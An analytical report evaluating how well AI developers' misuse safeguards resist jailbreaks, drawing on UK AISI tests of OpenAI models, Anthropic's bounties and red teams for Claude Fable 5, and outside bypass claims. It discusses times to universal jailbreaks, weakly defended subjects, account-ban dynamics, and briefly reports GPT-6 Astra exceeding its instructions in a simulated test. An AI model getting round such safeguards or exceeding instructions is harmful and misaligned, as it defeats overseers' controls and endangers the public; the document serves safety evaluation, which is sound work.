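UK AISI found little sign that safeguards improve by themselves as models become more intelligent. Using data from a public attack competition, it compared models' resistance to attacks with their scores on GPQA, a benchmark of very hard science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can be easier to attack if its developer hasn't improved the defences to match. The effort a developer puts into building and testing safeguards seems to matter most.

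UK AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, however good they become. The cost of building a model with a given capability has been falling quickly, so it gets harder over time to ensure that every such model is well defended. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. UK AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. A safeguard that provides this delay can be worth having even if experts eventually break it. To claim that its safeguards are adequate, however, a developer has to show that they are good enough for the model it is releasing now.

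### In-scope requests and everything else

The seven-hour result concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. UK AISI found that experts can need much longer to jailbreak the same model in biology than in another area. Among recent models from different developers, some could be jailbroken with basic methods that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours.

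The differences between subjects have two main causes. First, developers build some monitors for a single category of misuse, and those monitors don't cover the others. Second, some categories are easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for help making a pathogen more dangerous, but security staff routinely look for software vulnerabilities. A classifier that blocked every question about vulnerabilities would stop many attackers but make the product useless to defenders.

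A jailbreak that unlocks detailed answers to in-scope biology questions is evidence against a claim that safeguards prevent help with biological weapons, but one that gets a model to write abusive messages is not, because those messages are outside the claim's scope.

UK AISI also found gaps inside the protected categories, where models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, so developers can't attribute every failure to the scope of their safeguards.

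The distinction probably also explains why people disagree so much about how hard jailbreaking is. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI says that jailbreaking looks very easy to anyone following social media and may look really hard in companies' papers. Both impressions can be accurate if people on social media mostly attack lightly defended subjects and companies mostly report on the subjects they defend best.

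Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much harder to protect. A user can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. UK AISI bypassed the safeguards on such models about as quickly as those on poorly defended closed models.

One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and reported that the filtering was effective and selective. But fine-tuning, in which somebody trains the model further on their own data, might undo the effect. The institute also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects less than it appears to.

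### OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, both of which depended on those safeguards. Its experts in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

OpenAI responded to the reports by making engineering changes, correcting places where the system didn't enforce the policy as intended, and retraining its classifiers. It also tested its monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found by hand and with automated tools. Some of the most useful findings came from testing the whole product. UK AISI discovered configuration faults that let harmful material through without any check, which a test of the model or the classifier alone could easily have missed.

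OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Late in the testing, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack that got past all the checks, and they triggered many warnings while developing it. A real attacker who did the same would probably have been noticed and eventually lost the account.

Of UK AISI's published findings on OpenAI, this one best supports the company's claims. It is also more specific than most, because it shows how two layers of defence work together. Even if the classifiers eventually fail, the process of defeating them can alert the people who monitor accounts.

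The evidence still has gaps. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the last attacks took, and the testers evidently could still find universal jailbreaks, though with more difficulty. OpenAI had also switched off account bans, so the testers didn't have to avoid them. It is reasonable to infer from the number of warnings that an attacker would be caught, but the exercise didn't test this.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

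By the spring of 2026, the published findings were about cyberattacks and were less encouraging. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with what its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such releases, had found that the cyber safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

OpenAI reports in the same card that UK AISI broke its safeguards in six hours. The institute's universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, and also worked in long exchanges in which the model carries out tasks with software tools. Because OpenAI chose the requests, it couldn't object that they were too easy or outside the scope of its safeguards.

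OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final version worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. Under a separate heading about other red-teamers, the card says that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from a set of external campaigns. That section does not confirm that OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability UK AISI found.

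OpenAI's claim could still be true. The safeguards could have been the company's strongest so far even though an expert took only six hours to break them, and the repairs may have worked. But UK AISI, the outside body that had found the serious weakness, was in the best position to say whether it was gone, and the card's account of the adequacy decision doesn't include that check. The stakes were fairly high because, in separate capability tests by UK AISI, GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

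In July, OpenAI made stronger claims about GPT-5.6, describing its safeguards as the company's most robust yet. It said the safeguards on Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models. UK AISI, again with grey-box access, tested the safeguards in several rounds this time and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round.

According to OpenAI, some of those jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. They also seemed to leave the model's skill intact on public benchmarks of offensive hacking. OpenAI was most concerned about this sort of attack, so it can't dismiss the findings as narrow failures that its threat model already allowed for.

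OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks and worked to block them before launch, but UK AISI expected that more testing would find similar ones. If so, the fixes addressed only particular attacks, not the general weakness.

OpenAI's report that safeguards block ten times more harmful activity is compatible with UK AISI's finding that they fail within hours, because the two results measure different things. OpenAI's figure is good evidence about casual misuse. Most people who ask for something forbidden probably don't spend a working day studying the safeguards, so a stricter filter can stop many of them. An expert looking for a way around the filter is a much harder test, so UK AISI's finding matters more for the claim that universal jailbreaks take considerable time and effort to discover.

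These two releases don't rule out an improvement in the safeguards between April and July. OpenAI gives a time of six hours for GPT-5.5 but says only that testers "often" needed hours for GPT-5.6. Its short account of the GPT-5.5 test also doesn't describe how much the testers could see. If they saw more in the GPT-5.6 test, the safeguards could have improved even if the times were similar.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards also includes no UK AISI result for biology, so readers can't tell whether the 2025 gains lasted or whether a jailbreak like the cyber ones would have worked on biological requests.

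### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so its safeguards mattered more than those of any earlier release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, states that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". At launch two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

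OpenAI supported this with its cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company generated the test prompts by having other AI models attack earlier GPT models, so older models were bound to do badly. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to train Astra. The comparison is still better evidence about known kinds of attack than about new ones people might invent. It also covers only the model's refusals, not classifiers or other safeguards.

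The safeguards chapter of the Astra card includes work by private organisations, but no UK AISI result like those for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A government test would have been a useful check on OpenAI's claim about the safeguards for Astra, the most dangerous of the three models.

UK AISI did publish a test of GPT-6 Astra later in September, but it examined whether the model would go beyond its instructions in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the testers switched off the classifiers meant to block cyberattacks, and that the model sometimes did go beyond its instructions. UK AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The test couldn't show whether those safeguards would have blocked it, or how well they stop a person who wants to misuse the model.

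The findings on GPT-5.6 may also apply to newer models. On September 22 OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The new models refuse more on their own, at 79.8% and 87.5% on the cyber jailbreak test. But if UK AISI was right that similar jailbreaks remained to be found, its warning could apply to these models too.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, made the need for good safeguards even clearer. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. UK AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

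Again, the model ran without the protections of the public version. According to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the public model had stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber help, and that broader access required an additional security review. OpenAI argues that these protections reduce the risk of misuse. They may well do so, but the December test provides no evidence either way. It does show that a single successful run costs less than many people's yearly phone bill, and what a person could gain from a jailbreak that left the model's skills intact.

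### Other developers and CAISI

All the government findings above that name a model concern OpenAI, which has published unfavourable results in its own system cards. A company that published nothing would look better in this list, so the findings don't show that OpenAI has the worst safeguards.

UK AISI says it was also collaborating voluntarily with Anthropic on model security by September 2025. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind that December, and in May 2026 it announced work with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. Up to November 2026, it had not announced a safeguard test of a named Google, xAI or Meta model in the title of any blog post. This is weak evidence that no such tests took place, because some of the institute's findings on OpenAI were published in the company's system cards.

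CAISI, the American institute, has evaluated the capabilities of OpenAI's models in areas such as cybersecurity and biology for more than a year. CAISI and UK AISI also assessed the capabilities of Kimi K3, and reported in July 2026 that it trailed leading closed American models in cyber skills. A less capable model is less useful to an attacker, but its capability doesn't show whether it would refuse to help. CAISI's verdict on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had to withdraw in June 2026, is separate from these capability evaluations.

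In July 2025, CAISI also looked for security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites and computers for a user. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, combined with another kind of attack, could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time.

These vulnerabilities were serious, but they weren't a failure of misuse safeguards, which protect other people from the user. The victim here would have been the person using ChatGPT Agent. The vulnerabilities were also much easier to fix than jailbreaks. OpenAI repaired them within one business day, but it can block every jailbreak that testers report and still expect them to find another.

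### Does grey-box access make the tests unfair?

The main objection to UK AISI's results is that its testers have access to information real attackers don't. Six hours of work by a tester who knows the exact policy and immediately sees each classifier's verdict might correspond to weeks of work by someone who sees only refusals. OpenAI says that in the 2025 tests, this access let UK AISI find some failures that would be much harder for malicious users to discover.

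Outside attackers lack the government testers' inside information, but determined ones can have much more time than a team with a launch date approaching. If that lack of information made the search ten times slower, six hours would become 60, or about a week and a half of full-time work. If it made the search a hundred times slower, four people could still finish the 600 hours of work in under a month. These multipliers are invented, but the lack of access would have to slow attackers down enormously before time alone stopped a well-organised group. UK AISI has also published research on automating attacks, which could make the hours of human work required less of a barrier.

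Lone novices, by contrast, may have plenty of time but lack the skill to use it, and much of the concern about biological weapons is that a model could help them. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to get past might be close to a complete barrier for novices, at least until somebody shares a working jailbreak.

A better version of the objection is that a tester whose account can't be banned can fail hundreds of times without the risk of losing access that an attacker faces. As an illustration, suppose each warning has a 1% chance of getting an account banned. Someone who sets off 20 warnings while developing a jailbreak would keep the account about 82% of the time, but someone who sets off 300 would keep it only about 5% of the time. The number of warnings may therefore matter more than the hours spent developing the jailbreak, although a banned attacker may come back under another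 name.

UK AISI's evidence on this point is much stronger for biology than for hacking. In the 2025 biology tests, the final attacks set off many warnings, so it is fair to say that a real attacker would have faced an additional obstacle. OpenAI's summaries of the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cyber tests don't include the number of warnings. The testers may have set off hundreds there too, which would give OpenAI a good reply to the finding. Without the number, the grey-box objection is a reason to be uncertain about the risk, but only a weak reason to believe that the safeguards are adequate.

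Giving testers this access complicates the results, but it has practical benefits. Testers find more weaknesses in the same number of hours, and the developer can repair them sooner. A negative result is also more valuable. If skilled testers who could read the policy and watch the classifiers still failed to find a universal jailbreak after several weeks, the developer would have excellent evidence for its safeguards. UK AISI had never had such a result as of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

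Institutes could run each test with two teams, one with grey-box access and one with only an ordinary account that can be banned. The difference between their results would show roughly how much the extra access helps. This would cost more, and the second team might run out of time, but it could at least narrow the disagreement over grey-box access, which is largely about the size of that effect.

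### Who decides what is published

UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that for its first two years, until December 2025, the institute mainly shared results within government and with AI companies. It then published combined findings from many tests in the Frontier AI Trends Report, but deliberately avoided comparing specific models or developers.

UK AISI publishes some of its most useful findings without naming the systems it tested. It knows which recent systems gave way to basic jailbreaks and which took many hours of specialist work to break, but a hospital or bank choosing between them can't find this out from the report. There are good reasons to withhold the details of an attack, especially before the developer has fixed the weakness. It is harder to see why the public shouldn't eventually learn how long each named system withstood attack.

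UK AISI publishes some findings about named models itself, including unflattering ones, such as those from its test of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. For the safeguard tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI's cards give the company's own summary of what the institute found. These summaries are short, and the one for GPT-5.5 covers the jailbreak, the repairs and the failed verification in one paragraph.

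OpenAI deserves credit for including results that weaken its own case. It could have said only that a government institute had tested the model, which would have reassured many readers.

Because the arrangement is voluntary, developers have some influence over UK AISI even if they never ask it to withhold findings. The institute needs their cooperation to see unreleased models and the inner workings of safeguards, and it could lose that access if it embarrassed a company too often. There is no evidence here that this has happened or that it has changed a finding. But the possibility makes it hard to tell why a system card contains no UK AISI safeguard result, as in the safeguards chapter for GPT-6 Astra. The institute may not have run a test, may not have finished in time, or may have found something that was not published.

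## Tests that developers commissioned from private red teams and bounty hunters

Developers also pay private testers to attack their safeguards. They hire red-teaming companies for a set period, or offer a prize to anyone who finds a jailbreak. The developer decides which version of the model the testers attack, how much of the safeguards they can see, how long they have and what counts as success. Changing these terms can turn a failure into a pass. Bounty hunters usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the public learns what testers found mostly from the developer's own system card.

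### OpenAI's private red teams

Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6's safeguards on June 3, 2026, and continued for more than a month. OpenAI gave them grey-box access similar to UK AISI's, through an API that otherwise behaved like the finished product. The testers had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches, so they already knew its policies and could build on old attacks. OpenAI changed the safeguards as reports came in and says it mitigated every finding before launch.

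OpenAI's account leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't name the organisations or say how many hours they worked, how many weaknesses they found, how many of their jailbreaks were universal, or whether the teams that reported the weaknesses tested the repairs. It could have written the same sentence whether the teams found a few trivial weaknesses or many serious ones. Since UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, the private teams may well have found some too.

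For an earlier test, the research nonprofit FAR.AI worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 in 2025 and described the result in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. It found that the safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were stronger than those of older models such as o3, but it also got past all of the real-time safeguards. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability before release, so "all findings were mitigated before launch" would have been a true summary of this test too.

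SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also publishes its own accounts of its tests. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biological content filters so that the testers could see what the model was capable of. SecureBio found the model highly capable on all its biology benchmarks. This agrees with OpenAI's summary in the system card that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Neither account shows whether the filters work.

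SecureBio tested the filters separately, and OpenAI reports the results in the card for GPT-6 Astra. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also allowed slightly fewer harmless requests, 95.3% against Sol's 99%. Sol's 66.2% is far below the 94.3% it scored on OpenAI's own test, even without classifiers. SecureBio noted that the answers Sol did give varied in how risky they were. Much of the gap probably comes from the two organisations' different views of what a model should refuse, but a developer that writes its own test can also easily get a more favourable result.

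Four private organisations tested Astra for jailbreaks too, and this time none found one that met OpenAI's criteria, but the criteria had changed. In July, testers passed the first stage for GPT-5.6 by getting prohibited output on several examples, so a jailbreak could pass even if the answers were useless. For Astra in September, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and also leave the model good at the task. OpenAI screened cyber jailbreaks on part of ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and then ran the full benchmark.

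The new definition is arguably better because it is closer to real harm. It also makes a clean result easier to get, so comparing the two cards isn't enough to show that the safeguards improved. OpenAI's internal testers, who could read the model's chain of thought and the internal policies, still found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it added mitigations for them. For the private teams, the card mentions only feedback on blocking decisions, so they may have missed these jailbreaks because they could see less.

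### Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 (June 9, 2026) gives a much fuller account. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a cyber request, the system usually passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but didn't claim they were perfect.

To test its safeguards, Anthropic wrote a series of offensive cybersecurity tasks, such as developing ransomware, that older Claude models could usually complete. If a tester failed at one, the likely reason was the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill.

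Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, hosted a two-part bounty. In the public part, people attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. By June 5 they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks with legitimate uses, but no universal one. In the private part, vetted participants attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded.

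The 1,000 hours work out at one attempt every 36 seconds, so many of the attempts must have been quick tries, and the figure is probably less impressive than it sounds. At the same pace, the 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 would have taken about 20 hours, although vetted experts may well have worked more slowly.

Anthropic lists other limitations. Participants had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios on one test, against 13% for human participants. That test measured prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, so the numbers don't carry over to jailbreaks, but they suggest that a contest limited to manual attacks can miss a lot. Anthropic's own automated attacker,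 which could go back after a block, completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.

Anthropic also used several companies, which mostly attacked the modified Opus 4.8:

- Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt its attack to the launch version of the safeguards. It spent roughly five more days trying a published technique and found no universal jailbreak, although it got some answers to single questions.
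- 10a Labs worked for about 20 hours on one ransomware task and failed.
- ALICE found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it couldn't get the model to complete any task.
- An unnamed partner tested the launch version of Fable 5 with single harmful requests. The model complied with none, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

These results are fairly consistent with Anthropic's expectation of several days, but less consistent with the impression the unnamed partner's 0% gives on its own. Although the launch safeguards scored perfectly against 30 known attacks, UK AISI took a few hours to develop a new jailbreak that got answers to single offensive questions.

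### Public challenges and bounties

Anthropic held an open challenge in February 2025 to test an early version of its classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that over eight days, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with Claude, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak.

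This exercise was unusually informative because the public learned how many people took part, what they had to do and that somebody won. Later programmes have mostly been more private. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the company's next bounty, which gave participants early access to updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes what is now a standing programme for biological jailbreaks, in which accepted applicants get free access to a model with the latest classifiers.

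OpenAI has run its biology bounties after release, so they can't have supported the adequacy claims it made at launch. Its *Bio bug bounty* invited attacks on ChatGPT Agent, which was already available. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) began testing on September 16, forty days after the model came out. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered only the desktop version of the coding tool Codex. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this bounty into a continuing private programme.

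| Target | Start | What a universal jailbreak had to do | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early classifiers | February 2025 | Pass eight levels | $20,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with updated classifiers | 2025 | Get past the classifiers, as verified by Anthropic | $25,000 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2025 | Answer ten questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | Answer ten questions | $25,000 |
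| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Answer five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| Anthropic's latest model | Standing (terms of March 2026) | Answer a confidential set of biology questions in detail | $35,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Defeat OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement whether anyone had won the GPT-5.5 prize. The company doubled the prize less than three weeks before testing ended, which might mean nobody had won it, but this is a guess. Anthropic's terms also give no results. Its bounty hunters must have found some jailbreaks, since the company later aimed to match their combined total with an internal method.

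Anthropic added a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned to the market in July 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that the model's withdrawal had convinced the company that the industry needed a consistent way to assess jailbreaks. Security researchers can submit findings through HackerOne, which runs bounties for many companies. Anthropic announced no prizes with the programme but published a draft scale for rating each jailbreak's severity from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical).

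The rating is the sum of four scores: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new rates 0 overall, however cleverly it defeats the classifiers. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious then but would be harmless now, because every scanner detects the flaw.

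The fourth score, availability, is zero if a trusted reporter keeps the jailbreak confidential. A universal jailbreak found by a paid tester who keeps it confidential is therefore rated less severe than the same jailbreak posted online by a stranger. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is a poor measure of how well the safeguards held.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 said that the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If the phrase refers to the draft scale, the claim does not rule out jailbreaks of high severity, or perhaps universal ones that testers reported in confidence. It is weaker than a claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a shared rating system, so claims of this kind may become more common.

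### What a search that finds nothing can support

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in N hours is e^(−rN), which drops to 5% when rN is about 3. A 1,000-hour search that finds none is therefore good evidence against any rate above three per 1,000 hours. It doesn't rule out a rate slightly below that, at which eight people working full time would find a universal jailbreak about once a week.

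A 20-hour search provides much weaker evidence, because it can't rule out a rate of one discovery every seven hours. If the private competition on Fable 5 really involved only about 20 hours of work, most of the evidence from the bounty comes from the modified Opus 4.8, and the value of that evidence depends on how similar the two sets of safeguards were.

The assumption of a constant rate is also unrealistic, because people differ greatly in skill. The 2025 challenge had 339 participants, but only four teams won anything. A random group of 30 entrants would have had about a 9% chance of including any particular person. Developers can partly solve this by choosing testers with a strong record, as both companies do for their private programmes. The total number of hours is then less informative than who worked them, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes neither the total nor information about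 who the testers were.

A large number of testing hours can also mislead because it doesn't show what the testers were looking for. SC Media reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-5 had undergone about 5,000 hours of internal and external red-teaming. At least three groups claimed to have jailbroken the model after its release. Both claims could be true if the red-teamers spent most of their time on biology and these groups attacked something else.

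The same problem affects the bounty results for Fable 5. 0DIN, a bounty programme that pays for jailbreaks of many companies' models, says in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it held eleven for Fable 5 before a different one caused the model's withdrawal. Anthropic's private bounty had found none. 0DIN has a commercial reason to advertise its catalogue, and it may count attacks that wouldn't have completed any of Anthropic's tasks. The two counts don't contradict each other, because the programmes don't share a definition of a jailbreak.

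Prizes affect how hard people search. Someone with a 5% chance of winning $25,000 after 100 hours of work can expect to earn $12.50 an hour, which won't keep many specialists searching for long. If they give up early, the developer can still report that nobody won. Anthropic evidently noticed this problem, because it continued the private Fable 5 competition with hourly pay, saying that the competition was difficult and that it wanted to keep participants engaged. Another option is to estimate what an attack would cost, as FAR.AI did in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is easier to compare what a criminal might spend with a dollar estimate than with the number of hours unknown people worked.

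### How independent are paid testers?

The worry that a company will hold back bad news about a paying client seems overstated when it comes to the search for weaknesses. A red team that never finds anything will struggle to sell its services, and a bounty hunter earns money only by succeeding. The developer also has a good reason to want the truth before launch, since a jailbreak that a contractor finds is much less embarrassing than one that a stranger later posts. FAR.AI and Trajectory Labs both found real weaknesses.

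Long relationships also make testers better at the work, as OpenAI argues, because they don't have to start from scratch with each model. But a team that has spent years learning one company's policies may come to accept that company's view of what matters. A firm that depends on repeat contracts also has little reason to complain publicly when the developer describes a serious finding blandly.

The conflict of interest is sharper when the developer decides what counts as a success. Anthropic awards its biology bounties according to its "sole criteria and discretion". Rejecting a submission saves the company money and protects its claim that the safeguards hold. Rejecting valid submissions often would be foolish, because hunters would stop submitting and might take their jailbreaks elsewhere. But outsiders can't check whether rejections are fair, since participants may not disclose a jailbreak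 without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Participants also can't reveal the test questions or which models they attacked. The GPT-5.5 bounty had similar restrictions. Its agreement covered prompts, outputs, findings and communications, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*.

A bounty hunter who thinks that Anthropic wrongly rejected a universal jailbreak can't publish the evidence. Disputes with uninvited testers can be public. SecurityWeek reported, for example, that Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after the model's launch.

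Some of this secrecy is justified, since the test questions could be as dangerous as the jailbreaks. But a developer could publish the number of findings at each severity level, the hours of work and whether the testers confirmed the repairs without helping an attacker much. It could also let the testers describe their own results. Anthropic did this for UK AISI in the Fable 5 card, which includes the institute's statement and its warning that it was still improving its attack. But the card describes the private companies' results in Anthropic's words.

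## Bypasses reported by outsiders in the days after a launch

Once a model is public, anyone with an account can attack it, and people who do so without the developer's invitation can publish what they find. They work under much the same conditions as a real attacker, since they can't see the safeguards' internals and can lose their accounts, so good reports from them would be valuable evidence. But many reports are only a screenshot or a press release, which rarely shows whether the safeguards failed at what they were built to do.

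The best-known of these testers uses the name Pliny the Liberator and posts jailbreaks on social media, often on the day a model comes out. Journalists, independent researchers and security companies publish similar reports, and some of the companies sell protection against the kind of weakness they announce.

### Three questions about a reported jailbreak

A reported bypass is stronger evidence against a safeguard if the safeguard was meant to block the request. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used automated attacks to put 7,826 harmful requests, in ten categories, to three Anthropic models. The strongest attack succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% of requests to Fable 5.1. But almost no requests about exploit development or ransomware succeeded on either Fable model. Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, while Fable 5.1 was weak on psychological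 manipulation, where 45.6% of requests succeeded. Those are real faults, but Anthropic's strongest classifiers aren't meant to prevent them.

A request that a classifier normally blocks may be harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says the company deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely benign, and that this safety margin was very broad at launch. A tester who gets an answer to one of these requests has bypassed the classifier without learning anything dangerous. Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so the tester has to check which model wrote the answer.

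Models answer some alarming questions without any jailbreak. *From safety research prompt to cross-model universal*, a post by a researcher who had been working at the AI safety programme MATS, describes tests with 179 forbidden prompts about weapons and cyberattacks. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of them when asked directly, almost always noting that the information was well documented and public, and refused anything more operational. A screenshot of one of those answers could be mistaken for evidence of a bypass.

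The next question is whether the answer was accurate and more useful than a web search. A tester without training in biology can't easily distinguish a working protocol from a plausible one that would fail. Automated grading doesn't solve this problem. The MATS researcher had another language model grade answers using a rubric for how specific and convincing they were, so a wrong answer could get full marks.

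Two studies suggest that a jailbroken model's answers can be more useful than an online search. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes a study that Anthropic commissioned, in which groups of eight to ten people with no relevant experience had two days to plan how to create or acquire a bioweapon. Neither group produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties, but the group with Claude Opus 4 did better than the group with only the internet. Promptfoo's *Novice Dual-Use Safeguard Bypass*, a security vendor's summary of another study, reports that access to models improved novices' performance on biosecurity benchmarks about fourfold, though benchmarks aren't laboratory work.

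Finally, it matters whether the method worked broadly or only once. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it was most concerned about universal jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain.

A single success doesn't show that a bypass works reliably, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. If a prompt works 5% of the time, someone who tries it 60 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success. A screenshot of that success will look the same as one from a prompt that works every time.

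### Claude Opus 4 and a footnote

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the reason was that the model had done better than its predecessors at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* made a fairly limited claim for the new safeguards. They were meant to stop the model from helping with long, end-to-end weapons work beyond what people could already do without language models, but not to block non-universal jailbreaks or requests for single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic also expected people to discover new jailbreaks and said it would have to respond quickly.

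Pliny got past the model's safeguards on the first day, "at least for the basic stuff", as Zvi's *Claude 4 You* put it. Anthropic's claim didn't cover basic material, so this bypass didn't contradict it.

FAR.AI, the nonprofit that later tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, announced that it had found a universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. But its published example concerned a chemical weapon, and Anthropic had stated in a footnote to its announcement that the safeguards were initially "focused exclusively on biological weapons". FAR.AI's testers later acknowledged that they had missed the footnote.

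Anthropic is partly to blame for the confusion. The main text of its announcement repeatedly described the safeguards as protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it should have said there, not in a footnote, that the claim excluded three of the four. Still, a chemical jailbreak doesn't refute the claim as the footnote limits it.

The testers kept working and, in about 40 person-hours, found a general method that did get past the biology filters. They reported it, and Anthropic patched it. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* confirms that FAR.AI found critical vulnerabilities in Opus 4's misuse safeguards and worked with Anthropic to mitigate them.

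This second finding is much more important than the first. The request was in scope, the method was general, and the developer took it seriously enough to repair the safeguard. The 40 hours it took also help show how strong the safeguard was. That is a week's work for one person, which is short compared with the months a weapons project would probably take. But it is several times longer than the chemical jailbreak took, so the filters did make the protected subject harder to attack. Account monitoring would also have many chances to detect someone who spent 40 hours sending suspicious biology questions.

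### OpenAI's models from August to October 2025

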